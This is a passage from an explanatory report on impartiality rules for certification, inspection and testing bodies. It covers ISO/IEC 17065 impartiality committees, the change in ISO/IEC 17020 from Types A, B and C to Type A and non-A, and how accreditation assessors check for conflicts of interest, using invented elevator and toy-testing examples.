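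Members who do act must respect confidentiality. They could report that management had kept the fast-track fee against their advice, but would find it much harder to publish the file of a client who had benefited from it. The confidentiality requirement protects clients' designs and makes it more practical to complain to the accreditation body than to a newspaper.

Under an exception in the same clause, management should not follow input that conflicts with the certification body's operating procedures or other mandatory requirements. The body writes its own procedures, so a manager could reject advice to scrap the fast-track fee because the procedure provides for it. It would make more sense to let the committee challenge the procedure itself, since its job includes advising on policy.

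Management should also record its reasons for rejecting such input, but "should" marks a recommendation in ISO/IEC standards, and A2LA says a certification body may validly choose not to follow this one. Assessors from the accreditation body PJLA may still expect these records, because the checklist in PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17065:2012 Working Document* (2024) includes a yes-or-no question on whether management documents its reasons. The document also says that the standard prevails if the two disagree. On invitations, PJLA asks only whether the body's impartiality policy requires it to identify and invite interested parties, so a body could answer yes without having invited anyone in years. A2LA looks at whether the body is actually seeking participants, and warns that a body that stops doing so could receive a nonconformity.

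The standard permits, but doesn't require, a better solution to the selection problem. According to a note to clause 5.2.1, a scheme owner or a government authority can run the committee. The certification body would then no longer choose the committee's members, although a scheme owner that earns money from each certificate would have its own conflict of interest.

No published study seems to have measured how well these committees work. *The impartiality of conformity assessment bodies is an integral component* (Samoilichenko, Priadko and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It analysed documents and asked 20 quality managers in Ukraine, each from a different conformity assessment body, to rate the importance of various impartiality requirements. It concluded that bodies usually document only what a standard directly spells out, because anything more costs money. If so, few bodies will keep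 the optional record of rejected advice, which a researcher would need to find out whether committees change anything. But only three of the managers came from product certification bodies, and ratings of importance are weak evidence of what bodies keep on file.

CASCO has already made the committee optional in a related standard. ISO (2006) announced that certifiers of management systems, such as those that audit companies against ISO 9001, would have to set up a committee for safeguarding impartiality. The 2015 edition of their standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, instead requires them to consult interested parties, which they can do through a committee. European Accreditation notes that the consultation must still be balanced. However, a certifier that consults each party separately may never have to meet with them together.

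### The 2025 and 2026 drafts

Product certification bodies will probably keep their mechanism for safeguarding impartiality. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2012 edition in 2024, and it remains in force while CASCO works on a replacement. CASCO first tried a short amendment, which national members voted on between 5 August and 28 October 2025. It would have updated terms and references and replaced "preventive actions" with actions to address risks and opportunities. ISO has since cancelled the amendment, and the European project for a full new edition began in May 2026.

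None of the changes listed in the summary published with ISO/IEC's final draft concerns the impartiality rules, and most were already in the amendment, although the summary describes the revision as comprehensive. Clauses 4.2 and 5.2 keep their numbers in DIN's table of contents. The new clause 8.8, on risks and opportunities, is part of the management-system requirements and doesn't replace the duty to look for risks to impartiality. Under CEN's procedure, the draft goes to a formal vote after the public enquiry.

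According to iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/oprA1:2025* (2025), the amendment would have shifted the definition of objectivity towards freedom from bias. The final draft also aligns its definitions with the 2020 vocabulary standard, so it may well make the same shift. Under the 2012 definition, objectivity means that conflicts of interest are absent or resolved, which an assessor can partly check from contracts and staff records. Bias is harder to detect from documents, so assessors would probably keep looking for conflicts of interest whichever definition applies.

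## Inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020: from Types A, B and C to Type A and non-A

A company that maintains elevators can get accreditation to inspect them, though not to certify them. ISO/IEC 17020 allows this by sorting inspection bodies into independence classes, each with its own rules on ties to the equipment they inspect. The 2012 edition had three classes, Types A, B and C, and the March 2026 edition has two, Type A and Type non-A.

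### Measurement and judgement

An elevator inspector first measures how far the car stops from floor level and how thick the ropes are, and checks whether the brake holds. Each has a limit, and another inspector with the same instruments should get much the same answer. She then has to decide whether a rope with a few broken wires is safe until the next inspection. The definition of inspection in the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 covers both tasks, although under some schemes or contracts she may only examine the elevator, without deciding whether it conforms.

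As with the air receiver, a building owner will find bias hardest to spot in the inspector's judgement, because two honest inspectors can disagree about a worn rope. A strict judgement may bring in a repair job worth several thousand euros if the inspector's employer sells repairs, but it exposes the employer's own poor work if the employer already maintains that elevator. The conflict can therefore make an inspector too strict or too lenient, and the owner couldn't tell which from the report.

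Someone relying on an inspection can find out who employs the inspector and what else that employer sells. The Type A, B and C classification in the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 showed some of this.

### The three classes of 2012

Under clause 4.1.6 of the 2012 edition, an inspection body's type depended on the organisation it belonged to and whom it served. Three invented organisations that inspect elevators show how this worked.

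A body that provided third-party inspections had to meet the Type A requirements, which meant being independent of all the parties involved. An example is a firm that inspects elevators for building owners and does nothing else.

Type B was for in-house inspection bodies. A Type B body was a separate and identifiable part of an organisation that designed, made, supplied, installed, used or maintained the inspected items, and it inspected only for that organisation. For example, a hospital group with 60 elevators might have a unit of four inspectors who report to the safety director, while the maintenance crew reports to the head of facilities.

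A Type C body was also part of an organisation involved with the items, but it had to be identifiable, not necessarily separate. It could inspect for its parent, for others or for both. An example is an elevator maintenance company where some technicians inspect both its own customers' elevators and elevators that rivals maintain. The company relies on internal safeguards, such as never sending technicians to inspect elevators they have serviced.

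The hospital's unit would lose Type B if it began inspecting a neighbouring clinic's elevators for a fee, even if nobody's duties at the hospital changed. It also could not be Type B for the hospital and Type C for the clinic, because ILAC lets a body have different types only for different inspection activities.

Neither a Type B inspection body nor its personnel could design, make, supply, install, use or maintain the items inspected. The hospital could have its own maintenance crew, but the four inspectors couldn't join it. Type A added purchase and ownership to this ban and extended it to the whole legal entity.

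### A yes-or-no rule

Two clauses in Annex A of the 2012 edition contained the main prohibitions for Type A bodies. Clause A.1b applied to the inspection body and its personnel, and clause A.1c to the legal entity that the body was part of. ILAC's P15, the application document for that edition, treats compliance with both as a yes-or-no question. A body that breaches either clause can't make up for it with a risk analysis and control measures, and has to end the situation or give up Type A status.

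Suppose one of the independent firm's 20 inspectors repairs elevators on Saturdays. The firm could keep her away from any elevator she has repaired, have a colleague review her reports and check the job log every month. Measures like these might well be enough under the laboratory standard, but they make no difference under A.1b. The firm loses Type A status for elevators unless she stops either the repairs or the inspections. ILAC accepts that some cases are complex to assess, depending on the items and the market, but the assessor must still decide whether the firm meets the requirement or not.

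ILAC is more flexible about clause A.1d, on links to separate legal entities, and lets a body address them through control measures. Type A status can therefore depend on how a business is legally organised. If the firm opens a repair division, it breaches A.1c and no safeguard can remedy that. If its owner sets up a separate repair company instead, the firm can keep Type A status by showing that he can't influence inspections. The separate company has its own directors and accounts for an assessor to examine, but the owner's financial interest in repairs is the same in both cases.

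A note to the 2012 edition allows a Type A body to buy, own or use items it needs for its own operations, and lets its staff do so for personal purposes. Elevator inspectors can therefore work in a building with an elevator. European Accreditation's *Question 47.2 Type A Independence* (2024) shows how narrowly accreditation bodies can apply this note. An inspection body wanted Type A status for inspecting other companies' clean rooms, which have filtered air. It belonged to a larger entity that used its own clean rooms to provide sterilisation and testing services to customers.

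European Accreditation refused, citing a clear conflict of interest. The clean rooms weren't necessary for the inspection body's own operations, and nobody used them for personal purposes. However, the questioner had quoted a different note, to clause A.1c, that permits use by "another part of the same legal entity", and European Accreditation didn't explain why it didn't apply. The refusal is easier to defend if, as the reply seems to suggest, the entity also sterilised or tested its clients' clean rooms, because it would then have been selling services for the kind of item it inspected.

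### What "items inspected" means

The Saturday repairer can't avoid a breach by never inspecting the elevators she repairs, because ILAC reads "items inspected" as the items named on the body's accreditation certificate or its annex. If either lists "elevators", repairing any elevator is a breach, even one in a city where the firm has never worked.

ILAC's reason is that an inspection body should neither influence the market nor be influenced by it. A firm that repairs elevators has a motive to fail those its competitors maintain, and barring it only from inspecting elevators it has worked on would not remove that motive.

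The same reading applies in markets with few suppliers, such as elevators, and in those with very many, such as food. This seems strict for an apple inspector who owns a small orchard and can hardly affect the price of apples. ILAC also recognises that in some sectors most potential inspectors are already involved with the items they would inspect, as may be true of AI evaluation. It says such bodies can choose Type C, which has the same competence and impartiality requirements as Type A and differs only in its independence requirements.

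Under ILAC's reading, the wording of the schedule matters. If a firm's schedule lists only hydraulic elevators, its inspectors could argue that they may repair cable-driven ones, although many buyers choose between the two. A firm whose schedule lists "elevators" couldn't make that argument, even if it did the same work.

ILAC also counts consultancy on the items as a conflicting activity. Its definition of consultancy is broader than the certification standard's, covering advice on purchase and use as well as on design, manufacture, supply, installation and maintenance. A Type A inspector who advises a building owner on which elevator to buy therefore has a conflict, even if she had no part in designing it. She might later have to report that the elevator she recommended wears out its ropes too fast.

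### Risks that remain in a Type A body

Type A status removes only certain risks to impartiality. The independent elevator firm could still get half its income from one property manager without breaching A.1b or A.1c. ILAC therefore requires a risk analysis from Type A bodies as well as from Types B and C.

A building owner who sees "Type A" on a report learns that the firm doesn't make or repair elevators, but not how much of the firm's income comes from the company that manages his building.

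### Type A in the 2026 edition

Clause 5.1, the new clause on independence, refers to a revised Annex A. NATA's clause-by-clause comparison lists four requirements for Type A bodies. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Clause | Requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A.1a | The body is independent of the parties involved | The inspectors work for the property company that is buying the elevators |
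| A.1b | The body and its personnel avoid conflicting activities; in particular, they don't design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the item inspected "or similar competitive items" | An inspector repairs elevators on Saturdays |
| A.1c | The body isn't part of a legal entity that does any of these things | The firm opens a repair division |
| A.1d | The body has no link to a separate legal entity that does any of these things, if the link could affect an inspection's outcome | A repair company has a contract that lets it choose the inspectors |

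NATA grades the change to Type A as major, but says it only clarifies the requirement. Two of the clarifications could still change whether some bodies qualify as Type A.

The "parties involved" in A.1a now include purchasers and regulators, though not the general public. If a city department that enforces elevator rules is one of these parties, its own inspectors aren't independent of it and would be Type non-A. A.1b and A.1c alone might not stop them from being Type A, since the department may never have made, sold or repaired an elevator. Classifying them as Type non-A fits the vocabulary standard, which can count such regulators as second parties. Accreditation bodies might still distinguish between a regulator's own staff and a separate state agency that inspects on the regulator's behalf.

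The phrase "similar competitive items" matters more for private firms. The final draft of the 2026 edition defines an item as the object of inspection, which can be a single object or a group. Under that definition alone, "the item inspected" might mean one elevator, and the Saturday repairer could continue. The added phrase prevents this and puts much of ILAC's market argument into the standard.

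However, they don't give quite the same result as ILAC's reading. A firm with only hydraulic elevators on its schedule could no longer let its inspectors repair cable-driven ones if the two compete for the same buyers. On the other hand, a firm with "elevators" on its schedule might argue that the large bed elevators it inspects in hospitals don't compete with the small home elevators one of its inspectors repairs. ILAC's reading would have ruled this out. Under the new wording, the assessor has to consider which products buyers treat as alternatives, and that is harder than reading a schedule.

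### Four kinds of link to another company

Clause A.1d lists four kinds of link between an inspection body and a separate legal entity that makes, sells, uses or maintains the items the body inspects. One is common ownership. An inspection body can share an owner with a repair company only if the owner cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. A similar exception covers the shared owner's appointees on the two boards.

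The inspection body and the repair company may report directly to the same higher level of management only if this cannot influence an inspection. They may share a manager for matters other than the design, supply, maintenance or similar handling of the inspected items, so one finance director could probably run payroll for both.

The last link is any other way the separate company could influence the outcome. The clause gives the example of contractual commitments that establish control or authority over the inspection body. A maintenance company that owns no shares in the elevator inspection firm could still control it through a contract that lets the company approve each report before the building owner sees it.

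All four tests concern the ability to influence an outcome, so an owner who has never interfered can still fail them. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Standard Application Document* (2026) lists powers that would count: influence over which inspectors go to a specific job or customer, decisions on conformity, an individual inspector's pay, and the remuneration for particular jobs or customers. It also lists the power to introduce different work practices for a specific job.

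NATA doesn't mention an owner's general power to appoint and dismiss the managing director. If that power counted, hardly any common owner could use the exception. But leaving it out weakens the test, because a managing director who owes his position to the owner of a repair company may serve that owner's interests without instructions about individual elevators.

The item on remuneration for particular jobs also needs some interpretation. Any client who negotiates the price of an inspection influences what the firm earns from it, but NATA's list concerns owners and their board appointees, and it was presumably not meant to cover ordinary bargaining. It is less clear how to treat a maintenance company that provides 70% of the firm's income under a contract with no unusual terms. An assessor could treat this as a means of influence under A.1d, or as an ordinary threat to impartiality that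 the firm has to manage, as the toy laboratory does with its main client. The reference to contracts that establish control suggests the second answer.

### What became of Type B

An inspection body that doesn't meet the Type A requirements must now meet those for Type non-A. In its comparison with the 2012 edition, NATA traces the non-A clause to A.3, the old Type C clause. It doesn't list A.2, the Type B clause, but it lists A.3 a second time as withdrawn, probably by mistake for A.2.

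Two requirements apply only to Type non-A bodies. The legal entity must provide safeguards that adequately separate responsibility for inspection from responsibility for other activities. With one exception, the same person must not both inspect an item and design, make, supply, install, service or maintain it.

| Question | Type B, 2012 | Type C, 2012 | Type non-A, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can it inspect for? | Its parent only | Its parent, others or both | Its parent, others or both |
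| Must it be a separate part of its organisation? | Yes | No, only identifiable | No, only identifiable |
| Can its inspectors maintain elevators? | No | Yes, but not those they inspect | Yes, but not those they inspect |
| What exception allows one person to do both? | None | A regulatory requirement | A requirement of the inspection scheme |

The hospital's unit is therefore no longer bound by the Type B rule that kept its inspectors out of maintenance. Two inspectors could each service 30 of the 60 elevators and inspect the 30 that the other services. This would satisfy the rule that the same person may not maintain and inspect the same elevator. But each would know that the other would soon be inspecting his work, which gives both a reason to be lenient.

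An assessor could still object that this arrangement doesn't adequately separate responsibilities, or that the hospital hasn't dealt with an obvious threat to impartiality. But the assessor would have to argue from general wording, whereas an assessor in 2025 could have cited a ban.

Some other changes partly make up for the loss. In the 2012 edition, an inspection body needed no documented contract conditions for work it did for its own legal entity. Clause 5.2.5 now requires internal agreements for such work. The hospital could use one to promise that its inspectors will do no maintenance and that facilities managers won't see draft reports, although the clause doesn't require either promise. NATA also warns that it may assess the structure of the whole legal entity, not just the inspection unit.

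Laws and inspection schemes can restore the stricter separation. Clause 5.1 requires a body to meet any independence requirements that apply under its scheme. EU law on pressure equipment has its own rules for companies' in-house inspectorates, and a health ministry could similarly require hospitals to bar elevator inspectors from maintenance work.

Schemes can also loosen the rules. Under the 2012 edition, one person could maintain and inspect the same item only where a regulatory requirement explicitly allowed it. ILAC took this to mean legislation or a regulator's published guidance. Under the 2026 edition, an explicit scheme requirement is enough, provided the exception doesn't compromise the results. According to the final draft, schemes can operate at the industry-sector level, so an association of elevator companies could in principle write the exception for its own members.

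NATA takes "explicitly" to mean "clearly" and notes that Australian regulations often have no independence requirements for inspection. If the person who inspects an item may also have to repair it, NATA requires the inspection body to tell the client, who must accept the arrangement. It suggests safeguards such as taking photographs, having the client accept the findings and keeping the replaced parts.

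These safeguards work well against unnecessary repairs, because the owner can ask someone else to look at the old rope. They are much weaker when an inspector passes his own poor maintenance. He replaces nothing, so there is no old part to examine, and he may not photograph a fault he would rather overlook.

### Reasons for the change

In its announcement of the new edition, European Accreditation describes the move from three types to two as a simplification that reduces ambiguity and improves practical application. The standard's foreword lists the change but gives no reason for it.

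The old classes left room for argument. A "separate" part of an organisation and a merely "identifiable" one differ only in degree. The hospital's inspectors might have their own manager but share an office, a budget and a deputy director with the maintenance crew, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether they were separate. Some bodies also fitted none of the three descriptions well. An elevator inspection firm whose owner also controls a repair company fails Type A, but it isn't obviously "part of" an organisation that repairs elevators. Type non-A covers every body that fails Type A, so the assessor only has to decide whether a body meets Type A.

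The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Publication of ISO IEC 17020:2026* places more weight on how a body manages risks to impartiality than on its organisation chart. This is reasonable, since Type B status depended largely on the organisation chart, and a separate unit could still be under pressure from the chief executive. But assessors now have the harder job of finding out whether two technicians are lenient with each other.

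The case for keeping Type B depends partly on who used the label. It mattered to people who relied on an organisation's inspections of its own equipment, such as the hospital's insurer or a safety regulator, because they could see from it that the inspectors did no maintenance. Building owners never had to choose between a Type B and a Type C body, because Type B bodies didn't work for outsiders. From "non-A", the insurer or regulator can learn only that the unit isn't Type A, and the maintenance company that inspects its own customers' elevators has the same label. The insurer can still ask how the hospital separates inspection from maintenance, but it will need to know that this matters.

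UKAS's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 17020:2026* describes the requirements on impartiality and independence as strengthened. That is hard to accept of the independence requirements for former Type B bodies, but it describes the impartiality clauses better. A body must still demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises each threat, and clause 4.1.4 now also requires it to reduce the threat's effect far enough "that the impartiality is not compromised". Minimising a threat as far as the body can is therefore no longer sufficient if its impartiality is still compromised.

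According to NATA, the management review must now also cover threats to impartiality, which ILAC only recommended under the 2012 edition. But the standard no longer requires internal audits at least once a year, so a body can choose its own planned intervals.

### The move to the new edition

According to IAS (2026), ILAC's general assembly agreed in October 2025 on a three-year transition to the new edition. ISO published it on 27 March 2026, so accreditation to the 2012 edition ends on 27 March 2029. A corrected version followed in June 2026, changing only the text on the use of outside inspectors.

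National accreditation bodies have set their own timetables within this period. INAB's *Transition Requirements for Inspection Bodies to ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026) sets an earlier start for compulsory assessments in Ireland than UKAS does. It also gives 30 March for both the publication date and the deadline, but 27 March is the safer date for an Irish inspection body to work to.

| Step | UKAS (United Kingdom) | INAB (Ireland) |
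|---|---|---|
| Existing bodies can choose the 2026 edition | September 2026 to December 2027 | January to June 2027 |
| Assessors use the 2026 edition for all existing bodies | From January 2028 | From July 2027 |
| Accreditation to the 2012 edition ends | 27 March 2029 | 30 March 2029 |

UKAS stopped taking new applications under the 2012 edition in September 2026. An existing body must submit a completed gap analysis at least a month before its assessment. For a small, simple inspection body, UKAS expects its assessment manager, lead assessor and technical assessor to spend a total of at least two extra days on the transition. That time has to cover every change in the standard, including new rules on software and data. Most of it is desk work, but the assessors also check during their normal visit that the changes are effective.

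If they find a shortcoming, the body has a month to correct it and send evidence. A body that misses the 2029 deadline can't claim accreditation, and UKAS will list it as suspended for up to six months while it tries to show that it meets the new edition.

The move should be fairly simple for the three elevator organisations. The independent firm has to check its owners, contracts and inspectors' outside work against the wider Type A wording. The maintenance company and the hospital's unit both become Type non-A under much the same rules as before, and the hospital's unit can keep its inspectors out of maintenance if it wants to. NATA confirms each body's type during the assessment and can change it later if the body's arrangements change.

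International guidance does not yet reflect the new edition of the standard. A mandatory document, Global ACI-TECH-2-001, replaces ILAC's P15, but UKAS (2026) lists it as having no substantive change to the text, and its title still refers to the 2012 edition. IAS's *Accreditation Criteria for Inspection Agencies* (2026) cites both editions of the standard but cites P15 only in its 2012 form. The yes-or-no rule should still apply, because A.1b and A.1c still contain flat bans, while A.1d has exceptions for links without influence. ILAC's reading of "items inspected" is less certain to apply, because the words it interpreted have changed.

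European accreditation bodies have begun to work on a common interpretation of the new edition. More than 80 people attended a training session on it in July 2026, according to European Accreditation (2026), which is collecting practical cases that need interpretation and has planned workshops on them for September. Until accreditation bodies agree on what counts as a similar competitive item, a firm that inspects bed elevators and repairs home elevators could be Type A in one country and non-A in another.

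## How accreditation assessors check impartiality

Assessors can check who owns a conformity assessment body, how it pays its staff and what it has written about its conflicts of interest. They find it much harder to tell whether someone softened a result to please a client. European Accreditation advises that an assessor who finds a missed or badly assessed risk also needs proof that the risk affects impartiality, and softening a result rarely leaves such proof.

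Accreditation bodies work under ISO/IEC 17011:2017. According to IAF, this standard requires them to combine on-site assessment with other techniques and to cover a sample of the assessed body's locations and personnel. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) describes how one accreditation body does this, from application to decision. Some details may have changed since then, because UKAS's publications page, *All organisations*, lists a new edition from March 2025.

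### Before the visit

Suppose the toy-testing laboratory applies to an accreditation body that follows this procedure. The laboratory gets 45% of its income from Client A, employs an analyst married to Client A's quality manager, and pays a monthly bonus for prompt reports. Its impartiality risk analysis covers only the income from Client A. Management hasn't considered the bonus as a risk, and nobody has recorded the marriage.

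The laboratory pays UKAS an application fee and sends evidence of its legal identity and a description of its management system. UKAS picks a lead assessor, usually a permanent employee, and normally at least one other person for a first assessment. Assessors must identify their own potential conflicts of interest. The laboratory sees their names and affiliations and has ten working days to object, for example to someone who works for a competitor. UKAS can overrule an objection it finds unreasonable.

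The assessment team may ask for documents in advance, including the laboratory's impartiality arrangements, its internal audit schedule and the minutes of its management review. An inspection body may also have to state its independence type. ACCREDIA tells its assessors to look for conflicts from ownership in company register entries and statutes, from outside ties in contracts and CVs, and from reporting lines in organisation charts and job descriptions.

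These documents would show whether Client A owned part of the laboratory. They probably wouldn't reveal the marriage, since a CV doesn't name a husband's employer. The bonus might appear in the staff contracts, or only in a payroll memo that the laboratory doesn't think to send.

### Watching the work

The visit starts with an opening meeting. The lead assessor then goes through the management system with the quality manager, while the technical assessors watch tests and examine records. UKAS describes watching the work as the most important part of a laboratory assessment.

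The laboratory normally gets the assessment plan about four weeks ahead, and where practicable one of its employees accompanies each assessor. An analyst may therefore have a colleague beside her when an assessor asks whether anyone has pressed her to change a result. But assessors can depart from the plan and spend longer on a subject, so they can ask for six months of bonus records without advance notice.

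An assessor can also check one kind of evidence against another. ANSI counts answers, documents and observations as objective evidence, and requires it to be verifiable. If the analyst mentions where her husband works, the assessor can check the job log to see whose toys she has tested.

Assessors can also look at changed records, because the 2026 inspection standard requires a body to keep both the original and the amended data, with dates. NATA also expects inspection bodies to keep records of all discussions with customers that are relevant to preparing the report. An assessor could search for results that changed the day after a client called. This works only if someone recorded the call, and an inspector who gave way to a client has a reason not to record it.

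For inspection bodies, UKAS assessors accompany at least one inspector on the job. UKAS decides how many inspections to watch based partly on how much the work depends on professional judgement. It lists nine things assessors should check at a minimum, including whether the inspector is competent, follows the full procedure and keeps complete records. None of the nine is specifically about impartiality. An inspector who skipped a check to please a client would fail the item on procedures, but she is unlikely to skip it with an assessor watching.

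Certification bodies must give UKAS a list of their forthcoming audits, and UKAS chooses which to attend. If its assessor sees a problem at the client's premises that the audit team doesn't report, she raises it with the team afterwards, away from the client. She speaks up at once only if there is an immediate danger to health or safety. Because she has seen the same evidence as the team, she can compare their conclusion with her own.

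If a certification body has an impartiality committee, UKAS observes at least one of its meetings in each four-year cycle. The EA Certification Committee's *Questions Asked and Answers Given relating to ISO/IEC 17011:2004* (2015) lets each accreditation body decide whether to attend, so other accreditation bodies may never do so. An observer can see whether a public safety official on the committee gets a proper hearing, which minutes may not show. However, the other members may be more polite to the official when an observer is present.

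### The worksheets

NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Assessment Worksheet* (2026), issued in August, lists the requirements that an inspection body should expect to be assessed on under the new edition. Beside each requirement, the body can note which part of its own system meets it. The body can fill in the worksheet to prepare and doesn't have to return it.

The table shows the main items on impartiality and independence. The last column gives examples of evidence an assessor could request; these examples are not from the worksheet.

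| Clause | Requirement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 | Commercial, financial or other pressures don't compromise impartiality | Contracts with the largest clients, files on disputed results |
| 4.1.3 | The body identifies risks on an ongoing basis, including those from staff relationships | Dated entries in the risk analysis, signed staff declarations |
| 4.1.4 | The body eliminates or minimises each threat so that it doesn't compromise impartiality | Job allocation logs, results of repeat inspections |
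| 4.1.5 | Top management is committed to impartiality | Policy statement, records of decisions that cost the body money |
| 4.1.6 | The body's structure and management safeguard impartiality | Organisation chart, job descriptions |
| 4.1.7 | Staff act impartially, and their pay doesn't influence results | Employment contracts, bonus rules, payslips |
| 5.1 | The body meets the requirements for its independence type | Company register, shareholder agreements, list of outside jobs |
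| 8.7.2 | The management review covers threats to impartiality | Minutes of the review |

An assessor can check some of these items in minutes, such as whether bonus rules reward passes. Clause 4.1.2 is much harder to check, because a contract shows what a client may demand but doesn't record what the client's manager said on the phone.

PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2012-Inspection Body Working Document* (2016) is a checklist for assessors, written for the previous edition of the standard. Its first question on impartiality is whether the body carries out its inspections impartially, which the assessor answers by ticking yes or no. No single record could establish this, so an assessor can reasonably answer only after working through everything else. PJLA tells assessors to note evidence of compliance, with dates and references to procedures, so that a reviewer can see the basis for a "yes".

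### Findings and the decision

If the assessor learns about the bonus from an analyst and sees that the risk analysis doesn't mention it, she records a finding. UKAS classes a finding as "mandatory" if it is a clear nonconformity, which the laboratory has to correct, and as "recommended" if it is a possible improvement.

The laboratory has to propose the correction itself, and the assessor can't tell it to scrap the bonus. UKAS bars her from offering specific solutions, and PJLA says recommending one would be a conflict of interest.

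The laboratory must also work out the cause of the problem and how far it extends. Establishing the extent can be more useful than the correction, because the laboratory may have to go back through the months in which a third failure would have cost an analyst her €300. The laboratory has up to three months to send evidence after a first assessment, and generally one month after later ones. If it disputes a finding, it can ask for an independent review within UKAS and then appeal.

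A UKAS employee who took no part in the assessment decides whether to grant accreditation. This decision-maker first reviews the report and the proposed corrections, then makes a final decision once the assessors have closed all the mandatory findings. The report has a section headed "Impartiality & Integrity", and the decision-maker can notice if its conclusion lacks support. However, the decision-maker has never met the analysts and is unlikely to spot a conflict of interest, such as a marriage, that the assessors missed.

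Accreditation then runs for four years, with yearly surveillance visits and a full reassessment in the fourth year. The separation of roles is weaker at surveillance visits, because the lead assessor can decide alone to maintain accreditation and may be the only assessor if the scope is small. UKAS doesn't cover every subject each year. Its examples of subjects it always covers include complaints, internal audits and the management review, but not impartiality.

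Impartiality can still come up in the management review. But if an inspection body holds an accredited ISO 9001 certificate, NATA may rely partly on the certifier's audit reports instead of fully assessing the management system itself. A certifier checking compliance with ISO 9001 has less reason to ask about an inspector's second job.

Buyers see little of this. UKAS keeps what it learns confidential but publishes suspensions and withdrawals, so a buyer wouldn't hear about a bonus that the laboratory corrected within the deadline.

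### Process or outcome

Suppose the laboratory states in its risk analysis that it controls the risk from Client A's 45% share with signed impartiality statements. An assessor may think this is far too weak. If her job is only to check that the laboratory has a process for managing risks, she can note that the analysis exists and move on. If she also judges the outcome, she can object that the risk remains.

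European Accreditation's *Question on impartiality* asks whether accreditation bodies assess only the existence and functioning of a laboratory's risk management, or judge its outcome too. European Accreditation replied that assessors should not judge the method a laboratory uses to assess its risks, but should evaluate whether the laboratory complies with clause 4.1.4. Assessors should raise a finding if the laboratory has missed a risk, or hasn't properly assessed or reviewed it, "and there is a proof that it affects the impartiality".

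Assessors have good reasons to leave the choice of method to the laboratory. A laboratory with five analysts may need only a one-page table, while one with 500 may want a scoring system, and assessors who insisted on their own preferred formats would produce inconsistent findings. Requiring proof for a finding also protects laboratories from an assessor's hunch, which matters because a finding can delay or end an accreditation that a laboratory needs to stay in business.

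The questioner also asked whether an accreditation body may declare certain relationships unacceptable in general. European Accreditation did not answer directly, and repeated the standard's statement that relationships don't necessarily create a risk. ACCREDIA does rule some relationships out, such as a laboratory manager reporting to the head of production. It also refuses to accredit a testing laboratory that uses equipment outside its control, such as a customer's, regardless of the risk analysis. Where a standard contains its own ban, as for Type A inspection bodies, the assessor can simply apply it. Certification bodies face bans too, but European Accreditation says that consultancy outside those bans only needs to have its risks evaluated.

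Requiring "proof" could mean that an assessor must show that a result was wrong, or only that the laboratory had a conflict of interest and failed to resolve it. The difference matters a great deal in the case of the toy laboratory.

| What the assessor finds | If she must prove a wrong result | If an unresolved conflict is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The risk analysis omits the marriage, and the analyst has tested 150 of Client A's toys | No finding | Finding |
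| The risk analysis omits the bonus, and analysts lost it in months with three failures | No finding | Finding |
| 4% of Client A's toys fail, against 7% of other clients' toys | No finding | No finding yet, but a reason to open more files |
| The instrument recorded 92 and the report says 88, against a limit of 90 | Finding | Finding |

The second reading fits the standard better, because an unresolved conflict of interest affects impartiality by definition. Clause 4.1.5 also requires the laboratory to show how it deals with its risks, and UKAS likewise makes the assessed body responsible for providing evidence that it conforms. If the assessor had to prove that a result was wrong, the burden of proof would move from the laboratory to her. When a laboratory has failed to update its risk analysis after a merger, ACCREDIA treats that failure as enough for a finding, without proof that a result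 was wrong.

### When nobody sees the softened result

Under the stricter reading, an assessor would rarely succeed. Suppose 30 of the 960 Client A toys that the laboratory passed last year should have failed. If she pulls the reports for ten of the 960 at random, she has about a 27% chance of including at least one of the 30.

Even then, the assessor may not recognise a biased result. A report with a lead reading of 88 looks the same whether the analyst measured 88 or 92. The instrument's data would show that the number had been changed, but not that the analyst had taken her sample from the part of the toy with the least paint.

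The laboratory's failure rates are easier to check. In about an hour, an assessor could compare the failure rate for Client A's toys with the rate for other clients' toys, but a difference alone wouldn't prove bias.

If assessors demanded proof of a wrong result, they would also reward laboratories that don't look for one. If the laboratory sends 40 of Client A's toys to a second laboratory for retesting, it may create the evidence an assessor needs for a finding. Without retests, that evidence wouldn't exist. Assessors can reduce this problem by asking how the laboratory knows its controls work. The laboratory could still choose its method, but it would struggle to answer if it had only signed statements.

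Proof is even harder in inspection, because a judgement about a worn elevator rope may not include a measurement to compare with a limit, and the owner may replace the rope before anyone else examines it.

### Assessor time

UKAS's estimates for the move to the 2026 inspection standard give some idea of how much time assessors have. UKAS expects to need at least two extra days for a small, simple inspection body, 2.5 to 3 for a medium one, and 3 to 3.5 for a large, complex one. The inspection body pays for the extra days.

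The two days for the small body include half a day for administration and half a day for writing reports. That leaves one day of reading, split between the lead assessor and the technical assessor. NATA's worksheet has 113 numbered clauses, eight of them in the sections on impartiality and independence. If the assessors divided the day evenly among all the clauses, those eight would get a little over half an hour.

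In practice they would probably get more time, since the new edition changed the independence rules considerably and the figures don't include the normal annual visit. Even so, in half an hour an assessor can read a risk analysis and an organisation chart but can't trace a year of decisions about one client.

### Pressure that leaves no record

Assessors are best at checking things that a body has to write down, such as its owners, contracts, reporting lines and pay rules. Informal pressure and private hopes are much harder to detect. For example, a sales manager might remind an analyst in conversation that a client's contract is up for renewal, or an inspector might hope that an elevator maintenance company will hire her. Either can influence the work without anyone giving an instruction, and the inspector may answer interview questions truthfully without revealing her hope if she hasn't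 admitted it to herself.

Evidence of some of this appears later. An assessor could ask which companies inspectors joined after leaving, then check how those inspectors had treated the companies' elevators in their last year. Repeat visits also help assessors notice slow changes, such as a client's growing share of income.

Complaints can give assessors information that no document contains. UKAS may visit without notice, or with a day's warning and no advance plan, if a complaint or a whistle-blower's report raises serious concerns. But people are more likely to complain about strict results than lenient ones. A toy maker whose product fails unfairly knows about it and loses money. If an unsafe toy passes, the maker has no reason to complain, and the child's parents have never heard of the laboratory. Complaints about leniency are therefore most likely to come from competitors or the laboratory's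 own staff.

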